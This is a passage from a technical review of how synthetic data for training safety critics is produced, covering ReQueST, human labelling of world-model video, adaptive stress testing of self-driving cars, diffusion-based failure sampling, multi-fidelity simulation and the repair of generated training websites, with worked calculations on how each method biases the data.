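| Navigation | Start in the opposite corner | λ = 0 |
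| Car Racing | None | λ = ∞ |

They attribute the pattern to how much the test differs from the training environment. If the agent will meet unfamiliar states, it needs labels for them, but a strong preference for realism keeps the search away from those states. If the test resembles training, searching beyond familiar states helps little.

The navigation result was a foregone conclusion. Reddy and colleagues built the task as a sanity check in which zero should win and λ = ∞ should fail, and they tested only those two values. An illustrative calculation shows how little realism the task could tolerate. Suppose the dynamics model's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. A jump of length 1 exceeds the longest possible step by 0.99, so its log-likelihood is lower than an ordinary step's by

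0.99² / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 4,900

The reward is −10 for an unsafe state and 0 for a neutral one, so the danger-seeking J gains at most 10 by choosing the trap over a neutral state. Any λ above about 0.002 would therefore keep the query out of the trap. A query of 100 or more steps could have reached the trap at a legal speed, but every query in this task had only one step. The result shows that realism can be a handicap when queries are this short, but it doesn't show that implausible trajectories are generally better.

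The generative model had trained on all ten digits, although the training environment contained only 5 to 9. A moderate λ probably worked best because it let the search reach the missing digits while keeping the images recognisable as digits.

In Car Racing, optimising the formula directly produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high, so Reddy and colleagues started each query from a real recorded state and limited the search to next states that the dynamics model proposed. With λ = 0, the search for novelty still took the car to the white void at the edge of the map, while with λ = ∞ the car stood still.

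Even at its strictest setting, the likelihood term only restricts the search to trajectories that agree with the dynamics model. It does not correct the model, so the search would still reproduce errors such as the imagined jump out of the rectangle in Seo and colleagues' car experiment.

The experiments also involved no human labellers, since all the labels came from simulated users with access to the true reward. For the digits, the simulated user was a classifier that compared each image with its nearest neighbours in a labelled collection, so it returned a digit even for a grainy smear. People are less dependable, and an attempt in the early 1990s to train a network on handwritten digits with synthetic queries failed because they could not reliably label blurs halfway between a 5 and a 7. Reddy and colleagues mention that unfamiliar queries can be hard for a user to interpret, but their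 study could not measure how often a person would mislabel one.

### Contractors watching generated video

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced the simulated users with paid contractors. The agent sees a simulated 3D arena in first person and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version of the arena it can fall off the edge, and in another it must not touch two red blocks.

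Twenty contractors spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay out of danger, and their 15,000 recordings trained the world model. Labelling took only 10 person-hours. A contractor watched imagined clips and drew a curve of how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve had to drop to the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close to the edge or a block. The first 500 clips came from random actions and the next 200 from searches for high or low predicted reward. These searches changed only the actions, which corresponds to λ = ∞.

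In the arena with the open edge, ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in the best case. All of the falls in ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. After training, the ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. The standard agent ate all three, and an agent that moved at random ate one.

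Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the training without any recordings of accidents. This left the world model with no examples of a fall, but the agent was about as safe as before. The labels probably explain why this gap did less harm than the one in Seo and colleagues' recordings. The contractors gave the lowest score for being close to the edge, and safe recordings can show the edge from nearby. Some hazards have no such warning zone. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe becomes unsafe almost instantly.

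In the generated video, the world model placed the red blocks in arbitrary positions if they were not visible in the first frame, so the researchers restricted where the agent could start. Apples flickered as the agent moved, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. According to Rahtz and colleagues, these flaws reduced the quality of the human feedback and the agent's performance. Contractors had trouble judging distances consistently, and the poor video quality made this harder. The reward model's predictions also fluctuated as the apples flickered.

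The paper does not report how often the contractors mislabelled a clip, although the researchers did look for mistakes. They trained a small reward model on the curves, inspected the curves it fitted worst, corrected the errors and repeated the process. This finds labels that conflict with the rest of the data, but it would be less likely to find a mistake that the contractor made every time the video showed the same flaw.

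Contractors had instructions to draw a score of zero when a clip was too blurry to interpret. Zero was also the score for looking at a plain wall, and the training procedure grouped these frames with others that were close to neither an apple nor a hazard. If the picture became too blurry just as the agent reached the edge, the label would train the reward model to treat the situation as neutral. Rahtz and colleagues do not say whether this happened, but the rule risks missed hazards, whereas UNISafe's uncertainty penalty risks false alarms.

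### Letting people skip a clip

Another option is to leave unreadable clips out of the training data. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) gave labellers a skip button. In their method, DROPJ, which also uses Car Racing, people compare pairs of imagined clips instead of labelling single steps. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) had already used a learned dynamics model to generate such comparisons in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*.

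Kazantzidis and colleagues used human labellers because they consider simulated ones unsuitable. They argue that the game's reward function is defined for the real game and does not correspond to the frames that a world model imagines.

The user also replaces the search for trajectories that maximise J, driving the car inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds and deliberately visiting unsafe states. ReQueST's search needed more than three minutes of computing for each trajectory. The human-driven trajectories were more varied, and a car trained on them scored somewhat higher, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). That car spent no less time on the grass, which counts as unsafe in this study.

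The improvement in safety came from asking the labeller first whether each clip is safe, and for a preference only if both are. The training target is 1 or 0 when safety decides the comparison, and 0.75 or 0.25 when better driving does. Errors about safety therefore add more to the reward model's loss. The resulting car spent less time on the grass than one trained on plain preferences, though it covered less road than the better of the two plain-preference versions.

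Two people labelled the same 600 pairs. Both skipped 172 of them, and only one of them skipped another 38, so 35% lacked an answer from at least one labeller. Some of these clips contained hallucinated images and others showed ambiguous driving. The paper does not give separate counts. When both people answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs with an unsafe clip and 23% of the pairs with two safe clips.

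This is the most direct evidence here on how people handle imagined scenes, and it is fairly encouraging for a hazard as obvious as driving onto grass. But two people can agree and both be wrong if they misread a flawed image in the same way. Skipping queries also removes whatever the world model renders badly. If that includes rare hazards, the reward model will have the fewest labels where labels matter most. When Kazantzidis and colleagues added potholes and other cars to the game, they raised the number of queries from 500 to 1,500, partly because hallucinations forced people to skip more of them.

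The researchers corrupted some of the answers to test how much mislabelling the method could tolerate. When 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong, the car still kept off the grass and its score fell only modestly. Wrong answers about unsafe clips did far more damage. DROPJ showed some resistance to error rates up to 10% but broke down above 15%. The 2% disagreement between the labellers is well below that level. However, these errors were introduced artificially, whereas a recurring flaw in the video could push many labels in the same direction and teach the reward model a consistent wrong rule.

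Kazantzidis and colleagues retrained the world model on 25 recordings instead of 600 and collected new labels. The car's performance declined only slightly, even though the model could barely render a turn. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. A labeller may recognise road and grass in poor video because their colours differ so plainly, but might not recognise a small obstacle.

The reward model seems to have relied on the same colours. When the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass in the real game, the car still drove well. When they changed both, its performance dropped sharply. The researchers think the model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. Even if the labellers judged every clip correctly, the model could still learn colour, because the colours matched the correct answer throughout the training data.

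## Crashes found by adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for probable failures of a finished system, much as ReQueST searches for trajectories that are both informative and probable. In AST, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements. Its reward is highest when the tested system fails under disturbances to which a statistical model assigns high probability, which builds a plausibility constraint into the search.

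Engineers first used AST on aircraft collision avoidance and later on self-driving cars, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers it as a method for ships. All these studies test systems, and none trains a safety critic on the crashes. But AST is an obvious source of training data because it produces crashes on demand, and the published crashes are detailed enough to infer what a critic would learn from them.

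### The most likely failure path

In many settings an adversary can almost always cause a failure. An oncoming car can swerve into our lane at the last moment, and no driver could avoid it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore ask which failure is most likely. They define the most likely failure path as the sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on that maximises

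∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ)

on the condition that the run ends in failure. Here p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s, according to a model that engineers build from expert knowledge or data.

The agent's reward has three parts:

- At each step before the end, it receives log p(x | s), which is lower for less likely disturbances.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed reward of zero or more.
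- If the run ends without a failure, it pays a penalty equal to the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

The agent maximises the sum of these rewards. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the first part rewards likely paths. If the gap between the other two parts is large enough, the agent will first find a failure and then look for a more likely one. Lee and colleagues don't discount later rewards, because discounting would distort the path's likelihood.

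### Distance in place of likelihood

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies AST to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the agent sets two accelerations for each pedestrian and four errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity. The disturbance model is Gaussian with a mean of zero, so the average pedestrian keeps a constant velocity and the average measurement is correct.

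They replaced the log-likelihood with a penalty based on the Mahalanobis distance:

M = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the disturbance, μ is its mean and Σ is its covariance matrix. If the disturbance is a single number, M is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If it consists of several independent numbers, M is the square root of the sum of the squares of these distances.

*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses a simpler version of the reward. The agent receives 0 for a crash, −M at each earlier step, and −α − β × distance if the run ends without a crash, where distance is measured from the car to the nearest pedestrian. The paper gives α as −100,000 and β as −10,000. If these values are used as written, the minus signs cancel. The agent would receive 150,000 for ending a run with the pedestrian 5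 m away and nothing for a crash, so it would learn to keep pedestrians away from the car.

This is almost certainly a misprint. Koren and Kochenderfer describe the term as a penalty, and their agent found crashes in all 32 regions of starting conditions that they checked. The public software for these tests has the same constants with the right signs. In AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.rewards.example_av_reward*, a run without a crash receives a reward of −100,000 − 10,000 × distance, so a 5 m miss receives −150,000.

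The stand-in for likelihood has a more lasting effect on the crashes. At a Mahalanobis distance M from the mean, a Gaussian log-likelihood falls by M²/2, but the reward falls by M. Koren and Kochenderfer sum the unsquared distance. They report a net Mahalanobis distance of about 101 for the most likely crash in one training comparison, and the software's distance function takes the square root before returning its result. The table compares four sets of disturbances, with all other disturbances at their mean. The last column shows the earlier penalty of Koren and colleagues, log(1 + M).

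| Disturbances, in standard deviations | Gaussian log-likelihood lost | Sum of M | Sum of log(1 + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One push of 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Nine pushes of 1 | 4.5 | 9 | 6.2 |
| One push of 9 | 40.5 | 9 | 2.3 |
| Fifty pushes of 0.1 | 0.25 | 5 | 4.8 |

The first two rows are equally likely under the Gaussian model, but the summed distance is three times as large for the nine small pushes. If either would cause a crash, the agent will choose the single large push. It would even be indifferent between nine pushes of 1 and one push of 9, although the single push is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times less likely. The earlier penalty favours single large pushes even more strongly.

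The discount also favours disturbances shortly before the crash. Koren and Kochenderfer trained their agent with a discount of 0.99 per step, so the penalty for the same disturbance is 39% smaller at the fiftieth step than at the first.

The last row shows the opposite error. Fifty tiny pushes receive almost no penalty under the Gaussian model, but under either stand-in they receive a larger penalty than a jolt of 3 standard deviations. Koren and colleagues saw a related effect when they compared two kinds of agent. A tree search that tries many sequences of disturbances left small sensor errors throughout the run. In one scenario it scored −131, but would have scored −71 with those errors set to zero. The other agent, a neural network, kept the noise sparse and scored −62.

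Not every crash found using the stand-in for the exact likelihood involves abrupt motion. In the same scenario, the tree search made the pedestrian nearly stop and then turn sharply into the car, while the neural network found a smoother path that needed less acceleration. Neither paper includes an agent trained on the exact likelihood for comparison, so the size of the stand-in's effect on the crashes is unknown.

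### A pedestrian who walks into a stopped car

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing with the plain reward can keep finding the same useless failure. They simulated two cars, one behind the other, and two pedestrians at a crosswalk. A failure meant that the lead car came too close to a pedestrian or to the car behind it. They asked for 25 failures, and in all of them the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it.

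The disturbance model partly explains this. Its average pedestrian stays on course wherever the car is, so walking into a car is no less likely than walking the same path on an empty road. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a real pedestrian's behaviour could depend on the car's position and the pedestrian's attention. A plausibility constraint can only exclude behaviour that is unlikely under its disturbance model, and this model has no term for self-preservation.

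Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. The first encourages dissimilar failures. It divides each trajectory into n segments, takes the average position in each, and measures how far apart two trajectories are:

D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

Here c₁ⁱ and c₂ⁱ are the average positions in segment i. The reward for a failure is now proportional to its average distance from the best failures found so far, instead of 0. The search ran for the same number of iterations as before.

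| Type of failure | Plain reward | With dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now pointed to possible weaknesses in the driving software, but the pedestrian was still at fault in the other 15. The term rewards different paths regardless of who is at fault in the failure.

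The second change takes blame into account by counting a collision as a failure only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in more than a set share of the time steps. RSS defines a safe distance and the proper response when vehicles or people come closer than that. With the values Corso and colleagues chose, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour has to brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity once a pedestrian standing in its path is about 9 m away.

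They tested this with one car and one pedestrian, sampling 1,000 sequences from each trained agent. With the plain reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. In one example, a pedestrian walked into its side as it drove by. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one, sensor noise kept it from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

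The RSS reward also seems to contain a sign error. Runs that don't end in a qualifying collision receive −α − β × (share of improper steps), with α = 10,000 and β = 1,000 in the plain reward. As written, this punishes the agent for provoking improper driving, although Corso and colleagues assume that such driving makes a collision more likely. If the software used the same sign, the harm would have been limited because the term changes the penalty by at most 1,000. The new definition of failure would still have steered the agent towards collisions that were the car's fault.

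### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

Whether a vehicle broke a rule is a separate question from whether it could have avoided a crash. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) train an adversary to cause collisions that a model of a careful and competent driver would have avoided in the same situation. The adversary starts from a learned model of traffic, and the main driver model comes from a United Nations vehicle regulation.

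By that standard, 88.7% of the collisions on urban roads were the tested system's fault, about twice the share for the best of three other generators. Training and grading with the same driver model could inflate this figure, so Xiao and colleagues also checked the collisions against two other driver models. Under those models, the system was at fault in 79.7% and 97.1% of the collisions. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8%, and only 2.2% were unavoidable under all three.

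The share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where the adversary had not trained. Xiao and colleagues attribute this partly to driver models that only brake, because braking resolves fewer conflicts on a curve. Steering could therefore have prevented some of the collisions they count as unavoidable.

Lee and colleagues had already proposed another comparison for AST, a differential version that runs two systems in parallel and searches for likely disturbances that make one fail but not the other. They used it to compare ACAS X, a newer aircraft collision avoidance system, with its predecessor. Any scenario it finds is feasible in the sense used here, because one of the two systems avoided the failure. The method would miss failures that neither system can avoid but a better one could.

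### When nobody knows the likelihoods

AST needs a probability for each disturbance, which is hard to assign when the disturbances are drivers' decisions. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a driving policy on a simulated three-lane highway. Their agent gives each of the eight nearest vehicles one of five commands: change lane left, change lane right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. These commands have no natural mean to measure a distance from, and each driver's choice depends on what the other drivers do.

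They replaced likelihood with human judgement. People labelled states as dangerous or not, and a neural network learned to predict the labels. The network gives a range of predictions for each state, with mean μ and variance σ². At each step before the end, the agent receives

(1 − σ²) · β · μ + σ² · h

where β is a weight and h is a simple measure based on the gap to the vehicle ahead. When the network is uncertain, h counts for more, so the agent has less to gain from states in which the network is guessing.

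In one of two starting configurations, the median share of time steps that RSS classified as unsafe rose from 21% with h alone to 32%, so the crashes contained more dangerous driving. But the reward doesn't penalise unlikely behaviour, so the agent could make eight vehicles cooperate to trap the car without losing any reward.

Du and Driggs-Campbell's danger classifier is the closest thing to a critic in this line of work. They trained it on states from random simulation and from AST runs guided by h. Unlike a critic, it predicts whether a person would call the current state dangerous rather than the chance of a later crash, and it guides the search rather than protecting the car. They measured the crashes it helped to find but not whether it had learned patterns specific to the earlier AST runs.

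### Sampling failures in proportion

Even with a perfect likelihood model, the single most likely failure can be unrepresentative. If a pendulum falls left as often as right, a search for the best path may return only falls to the left. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, instead try to sample from the failure distribution:

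p(x | failure) ∝ 1[x causes a failure] · p(x)

The bracket equals 1 if the disturbance sequence x makes the system fail and 0 otherwise. Sampling from this distribution would produce each kind of failure as often as it occurs among all failures.

The DiFS method of Delecki and colleagues uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a sample in many small steps. DiFS begins with ordinary disturbances and records how close each one brought the system to failure. It then trains the diffusion model on the most dangerous disturbances, generates new ones, and repeats with a stricter threshold until the threshold reaches actual failure. For a simulated lunar lander that failed about once in two million runs, Delecki and colleagues report 520 days of sampling time when disturbances are drawn at random instead.

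Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, compared generated failures with crashes from about 800 million random simulations of a car at an intersection. The simulations took three weeks and produced at least 1,000 crashes for each direction from which another vehicle could arrive. The comparison measured coverage, which is how much of the variety in the random crashes a generator reproduced. For vehicles from the north, their diffusion model had a coverage of 0.90. They then trained a faster one-step copy, which would have ranked higher by crash rate because it produced crashes nearly five times as often, but its coverage was only 0.20.

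Sampling methods can also get the proportions of crash types wrong. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that, at the same kind of intersection, an older method that fits a simple distribution to the failures produced far too many crashes of a rare type and too few of others.

Wang and colleagues also used the fast copies in a planner that generates possible crashes at each step and chooses a path that stays away from them. It crashed in 11 of 130,000 runs, compared with 29 for the original driving software. The synthetic failures helped here, though no critic learned from them. The tests used the same simulator and noise model as the generator, so they can't show whether the generator's artifacts would matter on a real road.

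### A commercial truck

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares AST and DiFS on the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the generator adds errors to that vehicle's position as the truck perceives it.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a crash | Average log-probability of the errors |
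|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | No crashes |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

AST found far more crashes, but they required much less likely errors, while the DiFS crashes were about as likely as ordinary random runs. This AST agent received the exact log-probability, so the Mahalanobis stand-in can't explain the low likelihoods. The likelihood term is weighed against the penalty for not crashing. In short trial runs with a penalty of 10,000, 96% of runs crashed, with an average log-probability of −5,360. With a penalty of 1,000, 72% crashed, with an average of −2,124.

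The AST crashes also contained a clear generator artifact. Warner and colleagues extracted the typical error patterns from 300 of them. The perceived position has to shift left to cause the collision, but the agent first shifted it right, which contributed nothing to the crash. They describe this as a known weakness of reinforcement learning and attribute it to how the agent pursues its reward. The pattern was consistent enough that replaying the typical errors caused crashes in every scenario they tried.

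A likely crash can still be unavoidable. Of the nine crashes DiFS produced, Warner and colleagues classify four as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically can. They attribute the other five to the planner.

### What a critic would learn from these crashes

Suppose engineers trained a critic on the 25 failures that Corso and colleagues obtained with the plain reward. In each, the car stops well before the crosswalk and a failure follows. The recursive target would give a high score to standing still near a pedestrian, although stopping was the right response. A filter with this critic could then block braking at a crosswalk. The training data would also contain no examples of the car driving into a pedestrian, the hazard the critic most needs to recognise.

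The dissimilarity term would improve these data by adding other kinds of failure, and the responsibility term by removing many failures in which the car did nothing wrong. Corso and colleagues left combining the two terms to future work.

The AST runs would also mislead the critic about how often crashes happen. In the truck test, an AST agent caused a crash in 94.6% of runs, while random errors caused none in 2,000. A critic trained on the AST runs without correction would estimate the chance of a crash when that agent controls the sensors. Engineers could weight each run by how much more likely it is under the disturbance model than under the agent. But the AST crashes on the truck are so unlikely under that model that their weights would probably be close to zero, leaving the critic almost no failures to learn from. Failures sampled in the right proportions relative to one another are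 easier to correct, because only their overall rate is wrong.

Some of the marks that a critic could learn are specific to AST, such as the rightward shift before the truck's collisions and unnaturally quiet sensors. Under the Gaussian model at the crosswalk, six ordinary random disturbances have an average Mahalanobis distance of about 2.35 per step. An agent can reduce this penalty by setting disturbances to zero wherever they don't help to cause a crash. The neural network of Koren and colleagues kept its sensor noise sparse. If the safe examples contain ordinary noise, a critic could learn that quiet sensors mean danger. Using the exact likelihood would not remove this mark, because zero is also the most likely value of each disturbance.

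A critic could detect both the shift and the missing noise if it received the perceived positions over several steps, but it could detect neither directly from the simulator's true positions. A jolt would still show up in the true positions, because a pedestrian who suddenly accelerates moves differently in the simulation.

Engineers could test for such a shortcut by replaying the rightward shift without the leftward one that causes the crash. If the critic's score rises as much as it does before a real collision, the critic has learned the agent's habit. Training could also include runs in which the agent failed to cause a crash. These runs pair the agent's disturbances with a safe outcome, so they would serve the same purpose as the successful replays in CureWM. In the truck test, about one AST run in twenty ended without a crash.

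## Failures caused by faults in the simulator

Adaptive stress testing penalises unlikely disturbances but does not check whether the simulator responds to disturbances correctly. If an ordinary disturbance triggers a fault in the physics code and the simulator records a crash, the adversary gets the same reward as for a real crash. Correcting the fault removes the crash, but a safety critic that has already trained on it will raise false alarms.

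### How a search finds physics errors

The best-known examples come from evolutionary algorithms, which keep the candidates with the highest scores, alter them at random and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who use them. In one, Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, made of simulated cells, to travel across the ground. To save computing time, their simulator took larger time steps for robots with fewer cells, and the robots evolved to have only a few. The robots' lowest cells could then sink into the ground between steps, before the simulator detected the contact. The simulator corrected this with an upward force, which gave the robots energy they had not generated, and they vibrated across the ground.

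For a rough estimate of how much the time step matters, suppose the correcting force acts like a spring, so the energy it releases grows with the square of the depth. A cell moving down at 1 m/s can sink 1 mm in a step of 0.001 seconds and 1 cm in a step of 0.01 seconds. The longer step can therefore release 100 times as much energy.

Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some of his solutions produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Zero force puts no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so these solutions got perfect scores. A critic trained on such runs would learn to rate the most violent braking as safe.

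The robots and the braking software evolved towards a high score, not towards failure, but an adversary rewarded for crashes can also gain from such errors. The likelihood term can even favour a false crash over a real one. Suppose a real fall takes a push of 3 standard deviations, while a push of 0.5 sinks the robot's foot into the floor and the correcting force then throws the robot over. Under a Gaussian disturbance model, the push lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 for the real fall and by 0.125 for the false one, so a search for the most likely failure will return the false one.

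Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection does not show how often searches exploit such errors. They also consider the exploits useful, because each one reveals a fault that someone can fix. The soft-robot simulator, for example, got more damping at ground contact, a larger minimum robot size and a new rule for the time step.

### Replaying a crash in a better simulator

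Engineers who can't find every fault in a fast simulator can still check its crashes in a slower, more accurate one. This is called multi-fidelity testing. Replaying the same disturbances is often not enough, because a small difference in timing can turn a crash into a near miss. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore adapt each crash with the backward algorithm, a training method that works from the end of an example to its beginning:

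1. The adversary finds a crash in the cheap simulator, and the accurate simulator replays its disturbances to produce a sequence of states.
2. In the accurate simulator, the adversary trains from a state ten steps before the end of that sequence. It may depart from the original disturbances.
3. Each time it finds a crash, the starting point moves four steps back, until the adversary can cause a crash from the beginning.
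4. If it finds no crash within a set number of training rounds, the starting point moves back anyway. After five such moves in a row, the method rejects the original crash as spurious.

The first rounds start close to the end and are short, so the method can reject many spurious crashes cheaply.

Koren and colleagues tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The table gives the number of simulation steps needed to find a crash. The last column is for a search that used only the accurate simulator.

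| Shortcut in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps | Accurate steps, adapting the crash | Accurate steps, searching from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| State rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
| Car's tracking filter switched off | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| No simulated LIDAR | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |
| Simple simulator instead of NVIDIA's DriveSim | 265,450 | 4,060 | Not reported |

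In all five cases, the crash carried over from the less accurate simulator to the accurate one. In the first three, starting from the neural network that the adversary had trained in the less accurate simulator further reduced the number of steps needed in the accurate one, to 15,230, 2,840 and 2,750. The DriveSim run took ten hours.

Whether the method saves time overall depends on the speed of the low-fidelity simulator. With the tracking filter off, 112,000 low-fidelity steps saved 26,200 high-fidelity ones, so the low-fidelity simulator has to be more than four times as fast for the method to save time. In the LIDAR case, the method would save time even if both simulators ran at the same speed.

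All five case studies succeeded, but they do not show that crashes found in the less accurate simulator are usually real. Each study follows one crash, and Koren and colleagues do not report how many others they rejected. The adversary can also change the disturbances, so a success shows only that the accurate simulator has a crash near the original one. Engineers should train a critic on the adapted run, because the original may still contain the less accurate simulator's errors.

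A rejection can also be wrong. Koren and colleagues mention several cases in which an adversary that started from the network trained in the low-fidelity simulator found no crash, while one trained from scratch did. Engineers who stopped after the first attempt would have discarded a crash that the high-fidelity simulator could reproduce.

### Possible crashes and likely ones

Beard and Baheri (2022), in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, let an adversary move between a fast simulator and a more accurate one. It returns to the fast simulator when it reaches situations it has little information about, and it uses what it learns in the accurate one to correct its model of the fast one. They tested the method on a four-by-four grid where the adversary tries to intercept another agent. In the accurate simulator, some cells are puddles, where an agent's attempt to move succeeds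 only 20% of the time. The fast simulator leaves out this effect. Early in the search, the method found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search in the accurate simulator alone, but the advantage disappeared as both searches converged.

At the end, the method discards every failure that isn't viable in the accurate version. For simple simulators, Beard and Baheri suggest checking directly whether each transition in the failure exists there. They don't report how many failures this removed, but it would remove few of those caused by the puddles in their grid. If the less accurate version treats a puddle as dry ground, every move it allows is still possible in the accurate version, though moves out of puddles are less likely to succeed. A failure that needs three such moves would pass the check, although the chance that all three work at the first attempt is 0.2³, or 0.8%.

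A tester who only wants to know what can go wrong may accept that. A safety critic estimates probabilities, so it also needs data on how often the failure would happen. For complicated simulators, Beard and Baheri suggest sampling each transition many times, which could supply that data.

### Crashes that the cheap simulator misses

Replaying only the crashes can also miss runs that are safe in the less accurate simulator but would crash in the more accurate one. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such failures. A critic trained on the crashes confirmed by replay would then have no examples of those hazards.

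*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler et al., 2026) addresses this by choosing the simulator before each run. It first runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict whether the two will agree on the outcome. During testing, it uses the simulator that takes less compute only when the classifier is confident that the two will agree. Across three driving scenarios, this found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as testing only in the accurate simulator, with 31% fewer runs in that simulator. Choosing the simulator at random did not produce the same gains, so the classifier's predictions seem to help.

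None of these methods can detect an error that both simulators share. In the first three case studies of Koren and colleagues, the accurate simulator was the same crosswalk program without the shortcut. If its pedestrians walked into a stopped car, as they did in earlier tests, the check would not rule out that crash.

### Websites on which no agent could succeed

When no better simulator exists, engineers have to inspect the one they have. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) inspected simulated websites used to train software agents. A language model had generated the 500 sites, which included shops, banks and government services, each with its own pages, database and tasks. Only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed.

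In one shop, the task was to buy a wireless mouse for less than $30. The product list showed the mouse at $24.99, but its own page showed $34.99. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the cart, the site had no cart page, and no button could record the order as placed. Each page looked plausible, but no agent could have completed the purchase.

These faults lowered the agent's reward during training. Under Zhang and colleagues' full reward, the agent earns 1 for completing a task and up to 0.5 for progress on the way. It loses 0.01 per step and 0.2 whenever the simulator rejects a change to the site's records. On an impossible task, an agent that keeps trying until the 40-step limit loses 0.40 in step penalties and can never earn the 1. The learning algorithm counts a low reward against the agent's actions, even if every one of them was right.

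To find the faults, Zhang and colleagues combine fixed rules, such as a test for links that lead nowhere, with checks by language models. For each task, they also search for a sequence of actions that completes it. If they find none, they attribute the block to the earliest fault that stops progress. When several kinds of fault are involved, they assign the cause in this order:

1. A missing step or an inaccessible control, such as a form that the agent cannot submit.
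2. Broken navigation, such as a link to a page that does not exist.
3. Contradictory data, such as two prices for one product.
4. Invalid content, such as placeholder text where a price should be.

The order of the categories affects the statistics. The mouse task has faults of the first three kinds but would count only under the first, so the later categories may be more harmful than they look.

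Zhang and colleagues then repair the sites instead of discarding them, which takes about 18 minutes per site.

| Measure | Raw sites | Verified sites |
|---|---|---|
| Faults per site | 12.4 | 3.3 |
| Task-blocking faults per site | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| Tasks with a working route | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| Tasks that people completed | 36.9% | 91.4% |
| Updates that left inconsistent records | 18.7% | 2.8% |

The results for human users are a useful check, because they do not depend on the same search for a route.

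### Whose failure was it?

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many of an agent's failures come from the site. Every attempt at an impossible task fails. If the agent tries all tasks equally often and completes a share p of the possible ones, the share of its failures that come from impossible tasks is

(1 − f) / ((1 − f) + f · (1 − p))

where f is the share of tasks that are possible. For an agent that completes half of the possible tasks, this gives 68% on the raw sites and 10% on the verified ones. For an agent that completes nine in ten, it gives 91% and 35%. A better agent makes fewer mistakes of its own, so the remaining faults account for more of its failures. Sites that are clean enough for a beginner may therefore need another round of repairs later in training.

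The estimate leaves out tasks that are possible but unreliable because the site updates its records inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such updates by removing parts of their method one at a time. The agent trained with the full method completed 58.7% of tasks on synthetic sites it had not seen. Removing the rules that reject invalid updates lowered this to 48.1%, although the share of possible tasks hardly changed.

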